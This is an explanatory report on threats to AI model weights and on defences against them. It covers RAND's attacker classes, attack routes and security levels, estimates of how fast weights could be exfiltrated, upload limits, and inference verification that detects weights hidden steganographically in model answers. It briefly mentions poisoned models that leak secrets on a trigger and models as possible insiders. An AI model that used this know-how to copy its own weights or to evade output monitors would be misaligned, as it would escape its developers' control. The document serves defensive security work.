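# Theft of and tampering with AI model weights: the threats and the US federal response

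## What are model weights, and what does a thief gain?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone who has a copy of them, knows how the model's parts fit together and controls suitable computers can run the model without its developer's consent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep secret the weights of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and let customers use these closed-weight models only over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

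Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, argues that there is also a public reason, because a future model may be dangerous enough that its theft would harm people other than its owner. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what the field should do first. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked highest in importance, though three of the paper's twelve authors work for a firm that sells security testing to AI companies. Sabotage could mean secretly changing the weights or attacking the computers that run them. It is an open question whether the US federal government has focused on stolen weights at the expense of protecting those computers.

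### How training produces weights and inference uses them

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small computing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between units has a weight, the factor by which the network multiplies a number passing along it. Engineers use the word "parameters" for the weights together with some added constants called biases. RAND, like most people in the field, counts both as weights.

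The weights start out as random numbers. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples and have it predict what comes next in each, one token (about three-quarters of a word) at a time. An algorithm measures the error of each prediction, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. A weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small step size. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further, using chosen examples and rewards for good answers, so that the model follows instructions and declines dangerous requests.

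Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer turns a user's request into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer after layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights do not change during inference, and a copy of them works as well as the original on a computer that has neither the training data nor the chips used for training.

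### The size of the file and the cost of making it

The size of a weight file follows from a simple product:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists their format as MXFP4, which uses four bits, or half a byte, for each parameter. At that rate the model would take up 1.4 terabytes (2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes). The download is 1,560.94 gigabytes, according to Runpod, a company that rents out AI chips. Part of the difference arises because MXFP4 also stores an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which raises the average to 4.25 bits. The rest probably comes from parts of the network that Moonshot stores at higher precision. Precision greatly affects file size. The much older GPT-3 has a sixteenth as many parameters,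 but Our World in Data puts it at about 700 gigabytes, which allows four bytes for each.

Copying a weight file costs next to nothing, but the file is the product of expensive research and training. A single ordinary hard drive can hold Kimi K3. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The most expensive run up to July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to uncertain estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. These figures exclude most of the work that goes into developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final runs that produced released models.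 The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of this kind of spending.

The file may be worth less than $5 billion to a thief, who saves only what the next cheapest way to get a similar model would have cost. That cost falls over time, so stolen weights are worth most in the months before others catch up. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A thief can also wait for a free substitute. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

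### What a copy gives its holder

A company that serves a model over the internet sees every request. It can filter out dangerous questions and answers and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. These controls are separate software on the company's servers, so a thief who copies only the weights doesn't get them. RAND judged that a thief could readily use a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring" and named only two things the thief would still need: computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the plan of its layers and connections). The architecture is much less secret than the weights, since more employees know it and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weight file.

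Some safeguards do remain in a stolen copy, because post-training adjusts the weights themselves so that the model refuses certain requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a modest amount of training on examples of compliance can undo those refusals. The built-in refusals may also be weak to begin with. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports on a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, in which the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking operations.

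The same assessment gives a rough measure of what a thief would gain over someone who downloads an open model. The testers had models write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3, the open model, never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole intrusion once in ten attempts, and the best closed models did so six or seven times. For these tests, the testers had switched off the safeguards surrounding the closed models, leaving them close to the state in which a thief would have them. The sample is small and newer models of both kinds have since come out, so the results only roughly indicate the gap at the time of testing.

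A thief can also train the stolen model further for a special purpose, or use it to generate examples for training smaller and cheaper models. This avoids pre-training, the most expensive stage of development.

### Possession and use

Running a model of this size takes hardware that few people own. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) launch post recommends a cluster of "64 or more accelerators", the specialised chips on which AI models run. For reasonable speed, the chips must keep all 896 of the model's specialised blocks, known as experts, in memory, along with intermediate results for every conversation in progress. Each token uses only 16 experts, and so only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, but the next token may need different experts.

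That figure overstates the minimum. Moonshot recommends it because inference runs more efficiently across a larger group of chips with fast links between them. Recipes from the chipmaker NVIDIA for serving the same model use between 16 and 48 chips, depending on the type, and Runpod describes running it on one rented server with eight. A version that the software company Unsloth compressed to 594 gigabytes would need less memory but lose some quality. Hardware therefore limits how many people a thief can serve much more than whether the thief can run the model. A group that wants help with hacking or weapons research may need only one server. A company that wants to sell a stolen model to millions of customers needs many thousands of chips, which are scarce even for rightful owners. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, reports that Moonshot itself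 had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of frontier computing power, which suggests that a thief with large ambitions would most likely be one of those states or have its backing.

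Software is a lesser obstacle. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how K3's unusual design broke most of the assumptions built into existing serving software, the programs that load a model and feed it requests. LMSYS had the model working on launch day, with help from Moonshot and NVIDIA. A thief would have to do that work without that help, and without the developer's code unless the thief had stolen it too.

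A stolen copy also goes out of date, because developers keep retraining and correcting their models after release, and the thief would have to break in again to get those improvements.

### The know-how behind the weights

Having a model's weights does not necessarily tell someone how to make the next model. For example, anyone can download Kimi K3, but NVIDIA's documentation of the model notes that its model card does not disclose the pre-training datasets or how Moonshot collected and labelled them.

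RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats this know-how as a separate target. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. According to the report, stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen insight improves every model the thief later builds. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival who had learned of the method before its publication would have gained no working model, but could have used it to make any language model much more useful. The advantage can be large, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But an insight is of little use to a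 thief without chips, data and engineers.

Weights and insights need different defences. A company can confine weights to a few servers, and their size makes a copy in transit easier to notice. An insight may be in code, a slide or a researcher's memory, and can leak in one conversation. Drawing on 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of obtaining insights and propose five levels of protection, modelled on RAND's earlier levels for weights. The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, which means that each person learns only what their work requires. The experts agreed on the basic measures and on the danger from insiders, but disagreed over whether the strictest measures, such as isolated facilities and travel limits, justify the damage to research. Weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so a company that wants to protect its insights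 must also protect its weights.

### Copying, altering, distilling and attacking deployment

Security engineers distinguish three properties that an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data, integrity means only authorised people can change it, and availability means the system works when its users need it. Public discussion of AI security often fails to distinguish four kinds of attack that affect these properties differently.

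| Attack | What the attacker does | Property at risk | What the attacker ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Takes the weight file | Confidentiality | The model itself |
| Altering weights | Secretly changes the numbers | Integrity | Influence over a model that others trust |
| Distillation | Trains another model on the target's answers | Confidentiality of abilities, not of the file | An imitation |
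| Attacking deployment-side infrastructure | Breaks into or disables the systems that run the model | Any of the three | Users' data, control of the service, or an outage |

Deployment-side infrastructure means the data centres, inference servers, serving software, interfaces and accounts through which people use a finished model. An inference server is a computer that holds the weights in memory and produces the model's answers. An attacker who breaks into one may want to read customers' confidential requests or cut off everyone who depends on the server, rather than steal the weights. But the same break-in can lead to the weights, so protecting deployed models is partly a way to prevent theft. Companies can isolate these machines only so far, because commercial models must stay online.

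The best-known guidance covers only some of these threats. RAND limited its report on weights to theft, copying and mimicry, and treated integrity and availability as important but out of scope. Its later report on insights also concentrates on confidentiality. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted took a somewhat broader view, and their ten most important priorities include hardware that protects weights, code and data while a model is running. Woodward and Rogoyski go further and argue that much of the near-term risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain capable models, while regulators concentrate on the terms of their release.

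Open-weight models show why confidentiality and integrity need separate treatment. Under Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026), anyone who obtains a copy of the weights may use it free of charge, subject to the licence's terms. Theft is therefore not a concern, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a published model. The integrity of each copy still matters to whoever runs it. An attacker could post a doctored version under a plausible name, or change the files on a company's server after an honest download. A user can detect changes to the original files by comparing their cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with the one the developer publishes. This check does not work for converted copies, which circulate widely and lawfully. In August 2026, for instance, NVIDIA (2026) released a version of Kimi K3 in a different number format to suit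 its own chips. A converted copy's hash will not match the original's, so users have to trust whoever made the conversion.

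## Who might steal weights, and by what routes?

The thief of a frontier model could be anyone from an amateur to the intelligence service of a large state, and a company that can keep out the amateur may have no chance against the state. The most widely used scale of these threats comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 routes to the weights, estimates which attackers could use which routes, and defines five matching levels of protection.

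### How RAND built its threat model

RAND's 2023 interim report already listed about 40 routes, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. For the final version, RAND interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government security specialists, six were from the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access or are made to misuse it.

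The team also searched academic papers, company security reports, official documents and the press for real attacks. It listed a route if it found a case where the route had worked against some digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought the route new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, saw the draft scores, and debated them in workshops. The final scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the team overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible when cases of it were on record.

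This method can show that a route exists, since RAND found hundreds of real cases, but it is much weaker at showing how likely a route is to work against an AI company. Most of the cases involve other victims, such as banks, retailers and government departments, and nobody counted the failed attempts. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, where most of the evidence is secret. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo and colleagues therefore warn that their scores may well be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have, so they cannot easily correct the scores themselves.

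### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Comparable team | Time | Budget | Advantages at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
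| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to sensitive systems |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
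| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it looks for easy targets and may count as OC3 when it concentrates on one. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top states can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but an OC5 operation only a handful of times. Whether an AI company faces an OC5 operation therefore depends on how highly a foreign government ranks the company's models among its other targets for theft or disruption.

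OC3 is an awkward class because it includes both a disgruntled researcher and a foreign ransomware gang. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Other schemes record such differences. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which is about the misuse of open-weight models, presents RAND's classes alongside STIX, a standard format for describing cyber threats. STIX records an attacker's type (twelve terms, such as criminal or terrorist) separately from sophistication (seven levels). A single scale like RAND's is easier to write into a policy, but it leaves out motive.

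### Nine kinds of route

RAND calls a route an attack vector and groups the 38 vectors into nine categories. Four of these categories involve ordinary digital security.

- **Running unauthorised code** usually means exploiting a flaw in software. The break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the program's maker had issued a patch.
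- **Compromising existing credentials** means using someone else's password, key or login session. Criminals could rent a service that sends fake login pages and gets past common forms of two-step login for $400 a month.
- **Undermining the access control system** means breaking the mechanism that decides whom to let in. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.
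- **Bypassing the main defences** means finding a way in that nobody is guarding. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, through an access token that covered more than Microsoft intended. That is about 24 times the size of Kimi K3.

The last of these matters for weights because AI development produces many copies of them. Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model, and a researcher may make a temporary copy and forget to delete it.

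A fifth category covers routes specific to AI. Machine-learning software is young and changes fast, and developers often build it from components that nobody has checked. In December 2022 an attacker slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. The component extracted sensitive data from the computers that installed it. RAND also includes distillation and model extraction in this category. Model extraction means calculating the weights themselves from a model's answers. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way. The experts' opinions on whether anyone could extract a whole model ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

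Two more categories concern access that a defender may think impossible. One is unusual access to data or networks, such as breaking into computers that have no internet connection. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malicious software that had reached such computers on USB devices over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. Attackers can also pick up the electrical or acoustic signals that a computer gives off. Many experts think these signals carry too little information to leak a whole set of weights, but they can reveal the key that decrypts the weights. The other category is physical access. Thieves posing as overnight cleaners at the London office of the bank Sumitomo Mitsui installed devices that recorded what employees typed. RAND also includes armed break-ins and military seizure, and cites the soldiers who entered data centres across Myanmar on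 the day of the 2021 coup.

The remaining two categories involve people and companies that the victim trusts. In a supply chain attack, the attacker gets in through a supplier. The thieves who took financial details of 110 million customers from the American retailer Target got in through the company that serviced its heating and air conditioning. Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion and the recruitment or planting of employees. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her objections to US policy in Central America, and she spied for it inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Recruiters don't have to admit that they work for a foreign state. RAND suggests that one could find an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and propose a plan that supposedly slows it down.

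### Which attackers can use which routes

Nevo and colleagues scored every route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. These are 12 of the 38 rows, with at least one from each category.

| Route | Category | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in software that the victim has not updated | Unauthorised code | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | Unauthorised code | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
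| Zero-days at scale | Unauthorised code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | Credentials | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws in encryption or authentication | Access control | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra, less secure copies | Bypassing defences | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | AI-specific | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching computers with no internet connection | Data and networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
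| Armed break-in | Physical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Services and equipment from suppliers | Supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | Human intelligence | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing agents as job candidates | Human intelligence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not patched. One costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million on the open market, so most are beyond an OC2 budget. States can get them in bulk. Chinese law, for example, requires people who find such flaws to report them to the government before telling the maker. RAND treats bulk access as a separate route because defences that work against an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with fifty.

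Each score gives a range for the probability that one operation would succeed against one average technology company with only commonplace security. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20–40%, a 3 means 40–60%, a 4 means 60–80% and a 5 means more than 80%. Where a route consists of defeating a particular defence, the score assumes that the victim has that defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so the 5 for social engineering in the OC3 column does not mean that a criminal gang has a more than 80% chance of stealing a model. A well-defended company should do better than the table suggests.

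A low score can still leave a substantial risk of theft, because there may be many attackers. Nevo and colleagues describe a route with a score of 1 as likely infeasible, but that score covers chances of success of up to 20%. If *n* attackers try independently, each with a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10% and ten attackers, that is 65%. Real attempts on the same company are not independent, since they meet the same defences, so the true figure would probably be lower.

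In the full table, amateurs score above 1 on ten of the 38 routes. Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) score 4 or 5 on 13, and the most capable states score 5 on 20. Nine routes score 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for states. These include planted job candidates, armed break-ins and the defeat of electronic locks and cameras. (Nevo and colleagues count eight such routes in their text and "about a dozen" in their summary.) A company that has only dealt with criminals may have no defence against these nine routes.

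### Where weights are exposed

RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect its weights, and each exposes them to different people.

During **training**, the weights sit on a large cluster of computers that constantly reads and rewrites them. During **research**, staff adjust and experiment with trained models, so many people have a reason to want direct access. In **internal deployment**, employees use the model for the company's own work. In **public deployment**, customers send requests over the internet, and some may also see the probabilities the model calculates for each token or train a version on their own data. Both features give an outsider more to use in an attack than plain answers do. In **on-premises deployment**, another organisation runs the model on its own computers, so the security of the weights depends on that organisation's locks, staff and suppliers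 as well as the developer's.

Developers may also share weights with partners. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. Even under this restrictive policy, two large organisations have to protect the weights.

Three of the five settings involve running a finished model for users, so RAND's threat model covers deployment infrastructure, but only as a place from which someone might steal the weights.

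### Five levels of protection

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to classes of attacker. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts, one at SL2 most opportunistic efforts by professionals, one at SL3 crime syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading states. SL5 requires only a plausible case that the system would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

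Each level has a benchmark, a list of suggested measures that includes everything from the levels below. The scores helped to decide which level each measure belonged to. In general, a defence against a route belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that route. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, and a formal programme against insiders first appears at SL3. A company can therefore fully meet SL2 and still be highly vulnerable to its own staff, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

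The experts agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed on fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it does not specify which models need which level.

Others nevertheless use the levels as a common vocabulary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to move defences from SL3 to SL4. Some AI companies use the levels in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise stronger precautions for more dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that recommends security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for a model that could help people make chemical, biological,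 radiological or nuclear weapons. The review calls this wording vague. The company has also adopted only RAND's goals and principles, not its lists of measures, so outsiders have little to check.

The same framework argues that SL2 is enough because the people whom such a model would help most have modest resources and are unlikely to be capable of an OC3-level theft. This assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. A criminal group or an angry employee could steal the weights and then sell or publish them, so the user would not need the skill to steal them.

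A company's weakest route determines how well its weights are protected. Patching every server within the hour does not protect against a bribed engineer, and excellent defences around the main copy of the weights do not protect a second copy on a test machine. However, most thefts take several steps, and blocking any one of them stops that theft. An attacker who has tricked an employee out of a password may still have to get into a restricted network, read the weights and move a very large file out unnoticed. This is why RAND recommends several independent layers of defence, though the layers help only against attackers who have to pass through them.

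### What RAND advised companies to do first

Nevo and colleagues picked out eight urgent measures, which frontier companies had not fully implemented in 2024. They thought most of them feasible within about a year:

- Write a security plan that covers the full range of threats to the weights.
- Keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems with controlled access.
- Reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights.
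- Harden the software through which people and programs use the weights, so that it is difficult to copy them out.
- Set up programmes to deter and detect insiders.
- Build several layers of defence, in case some fail.
- Hire skilled outsiders to attack the company's systems as a real adversary would.
- Adopt confidential computing, in which hardware protects the weights even while the model is running.

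The experts strongly supported confidential computing, although it was the hardest item on the list and not ready for production use in mid-2024. They disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company cannot secure them without cutting the number to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Better software could make limiting access less disruptive, because most work with a model doesn't require the ability to read the whole file, and researchers can run experiments through a restricted interface instead.

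These eight measures would not keep out the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from those states, and that developing the necessary defences might take around five years.

### What has changed since 2024

The scores describe what was feasible when RAND collected them. Nevo and colleagues marked seven routes as ones that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password guessing and the five AI-specific routes. They did not mark the discovery and exploitation of ordinary software flaws, where AI has since made a large difference.

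In November 2025, Hodgson, Horton and Malone wrote in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* that the precise capabilities and timeline of AI-enabled cyberattacks were still unknown, but they urged governments to prepare for them. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in 2026 then measured some of those capabilities. The best closed models fully exploited about half of the Chrome flaws and usually completed the simulated company intrusion.

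The Chrome flaws were already known, so that test is most relevant to the first row of the table, attacks on software that the victim has not updated. Companies now have less time to install a patch before someone has a working attack. The results also raise a problem for the attacker classes, which RAND defined by numbers of people, months and dollars. If a model can do part of the work of ten experienced professionals, an attacker with an OC2 budget may be able to run something close to an OC3 operation. How far this has gone is uncertain, because results from a simulated network may not carry over to a frontier company's network, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. AI also helps much less with physical break-ins. But a company that chose SL2 in 2024 because it expected only OC2 attackers has reason to reconsider.

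RAND kept the definitions of all five attacker classes unchanged in July 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework from weights to research know-how. Some of the new expert ratings are more pessimistic. In 2024, amateurs scored only 1 for getting malicious code into the outside software that a company builds on. In 2026, the experts rated such software supply chain attacks as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the second panel was smaller, used a different rating method and was considering know-how, which is easier to steal than weights. Both panels were especially worried about insiders and other human routes.

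The 2026 report also describes AI tools inside a company as a new way for secrets to leak. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show employees material they have no permission to see, and an attacker who tampers with training data could make a model leak information when it receives a certain trigger. Some threat models now also count the model itself as a possible insider. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), for example, allows for "autonomy threats" alongside theft and sabotage.

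## How fast could weights leave a data centre?

An attacker who has broken into an inference server still has to get the weights out of the data centre, and weights are much larger than most secrets. Kimi K3, for example, fills about 1.5 terabytes. The defender also knows what normal activity looks like, because an inference server does little except multiply matrices and send out text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a November 2025 paper by Roy Rinberg and four co-authors, counts these as the defender's two advantages. The attacker's main advantage is that a popular service has to send out an enormous amount of data every day, which nobody can block without closing the service.

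### A rough estimate

A simple formula gives the time that a theft over the network would take:

T = S × c / (r × B)

T is the time in days, S is the size of the weight file, and c is the fraction of S left after the thief compresses the file. B is the amount of data the service sends out per day, and r is the share of it that can carry stolen weights without anyone noticing.

Suppose the model takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. If stolen data could replace all the traffic (r = 1), an uncompressed copy would take 1,000 / 1,000 = 1 day to steal. If only 0.5% of the traffic could carry stolen data (r = 0.005), the theft would take 1,000 / (0.005 × 1,000) = 200 days. The one-day figure is a worst case and would draw complaints, because every customer would receive stolen data instead of answers for the whole day.

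These inputs are reasonable guesses. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) also assumes a 1-terabyte model and estimates OpenAI's output at about 1 terabyte of text a day. The second number comes from multiplying the public statistics of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by four. A reader of the post replied that 1 to 10 terabytes was more likely, both for a model's size and for the daily output of a single data centre. With r at 1 and no compression, those ranges give times from 2.4 hours to 10 days. An attacker can use only the traffic they can reach, so someone who has broken into one of ten equally busy data centres needs ten times as long as someone who controls them all.

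### Upload limits and what they cost

The most direct defence is to cap how much data can leave the data centre. Ryan Greenblatt made an early and detailed case for this in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). A cap that is a physical property of the cable, or that separate devices enforce, holds even when the attacker controls every inference server behind it.

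Greenblatt hoped that a developer might be able to cap the total data a model ever sends out below the size of its weights. A company that spent far more computing power on running its best model than on training it would do better to train a larger one, Greenblatt argued, so total output should stay within a few orders of magnitude of the model's size. But a service that sends out the equivalent of its model every day sends 365 times that amount in a year, so for a popular model a cap can only limit the speed of a theft. Greenblatt, who disclaimed any expertise in security, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out every theft that didn't involve physically entering the data centre, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence.

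Under a cap, all outgoing traffic has to pass through a few monitored exits, and whatever customers don't need, such as rejected drafts and the model's intermediate reasoning, has to stay inside. Researchers who use the model heavily may have to work in an adjoining facility with its own cap. Sending answers word by word, as chatbots do, adds overhead to every message, so the company would have to bundle many users' answers together. The cap also needs a margin for busy hours, which an attacker can use. If the cap is twice the average traffic, an attacker can send out as much data each day as the service does on an average day, without displacing any answers.

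Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outbound traffic. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. The company also reported that setting the limits had helped its engineers by making them find out how data was flowing out of its systems. Anthropic's report on the same measures presents them as protection against non-state attackers.

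A company can tighten its cap without turning customers away if it compresses its answers before they leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how much smaller the answers can get. Two of its five authors work at Anthropic. The basic method puts the same small language model on both sides of the exit. The model predicts each next token, and the server sends only the information the prediction lacked, so a predictable word takes almost no data to send. The customer still gets exactly the original text. An ordinary compression program reduces most text to about a third of its size. On real chatbot conversations, the small model reduced answers to 18% of their size, and versions specialised by topic reduced them to 9%. In the worked example, Rinberg's post calculates that these reductions would raise the minimum theft time from one day to about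 5 and 10 days respectively.

Greater savings require changing the answer itself. When Rinberg and colleagues asked the model to restate its answers to mathematics and coding problems as briefly as possible, the results were 3 to 4% of the original size. In a more extreme scheme, a small model attempts the problem alone and then puts ten yes-or-no questions to the large model, whose reply is ten bits long. With this help, the small model solved 23 to 72% of the problems that only the stronger models had solved on easier tests, and 7 to 38% on harder ones, so the scheme still fails too often to run a commercial service. Much of the improvement came from making the small model question its own work. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the small model did better when it answered its own questions (10.8%) than when the large model answered them (6.9%), although there were only 34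 problems.

Exact compression requires both ends to run an extra model for every answer. The cap does not protect the copy outside the exit, so the company has to choose a model whose theft it could tolerate.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A cap does not stop an attacker who is willing to wait. Such an attacker would have to conceal the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a practice known as steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to limit how much those answers can carry, and distinguishes three speeds of theft:

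- **Fast:** the weights are gone before any human can react, for example because 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the file.
- **Intermediate:** the leak takes days or weeks, so a security team has time to find and stop it.
- **Slow:** the leak takes months or years, and the model may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it.

Upload limits turn a fast theft into an intermediate one. Rinberg explained in a reply to readers of the compression post that monitoring can then make it a slow one, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to send less data.

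The 2025 paper describes the problem as a game. An attacker who controls the inference server receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands in for the weights, and must pass it to an outside accomplice through a model's answer. A guard inspects the answer before it leaves. The attacker loses if the guard rejects the answer or if the accomplice reconstructs the wrong string. A good guard rarely rejects an honest answer and keeps the attacker's chance of winning barely above 2⁻ⁿ, the probability of guessing the string.

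If the guard would accept *K* different answers to a request, an attacker can send at most log₂ *K* bits through the choice of answer. That limit is zero if the guard would accept only one answer.

Language models come close to that. They choose tokens partly at random, but a computer derives its random numbers from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who knows the seed can run the request again and should get the same tokens. In practice a few differ, because chips round their sums and the result depends on the order of addition. In the paper's experiments, about 2% of tokens could legitimately have come out differently. If each of those had two acceptable versions, an answer could carry 0.02 bits of hidden data per token on average. Without any check, the limit would be about 16 bits per token.

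The proposed system uses this near-repeatability in three steps. A gateway records every request, answer and seed. An isolated server then picks records at random and calculates how likely each token was, given the seed and normal rounding errors. Finally, the security team investigates answers with too many unlikely tokens. Checking an answer is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing it, because the model can process a finished text in one pass. The server also doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

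Rinberg and co-authors tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method limited an undetected attacker to sending less than 0.5% of the maximum information. The worked example takes r = 0.005 from this result, which is also the basis for the paper's claim that the method slows a theft by a factor of more than 200.

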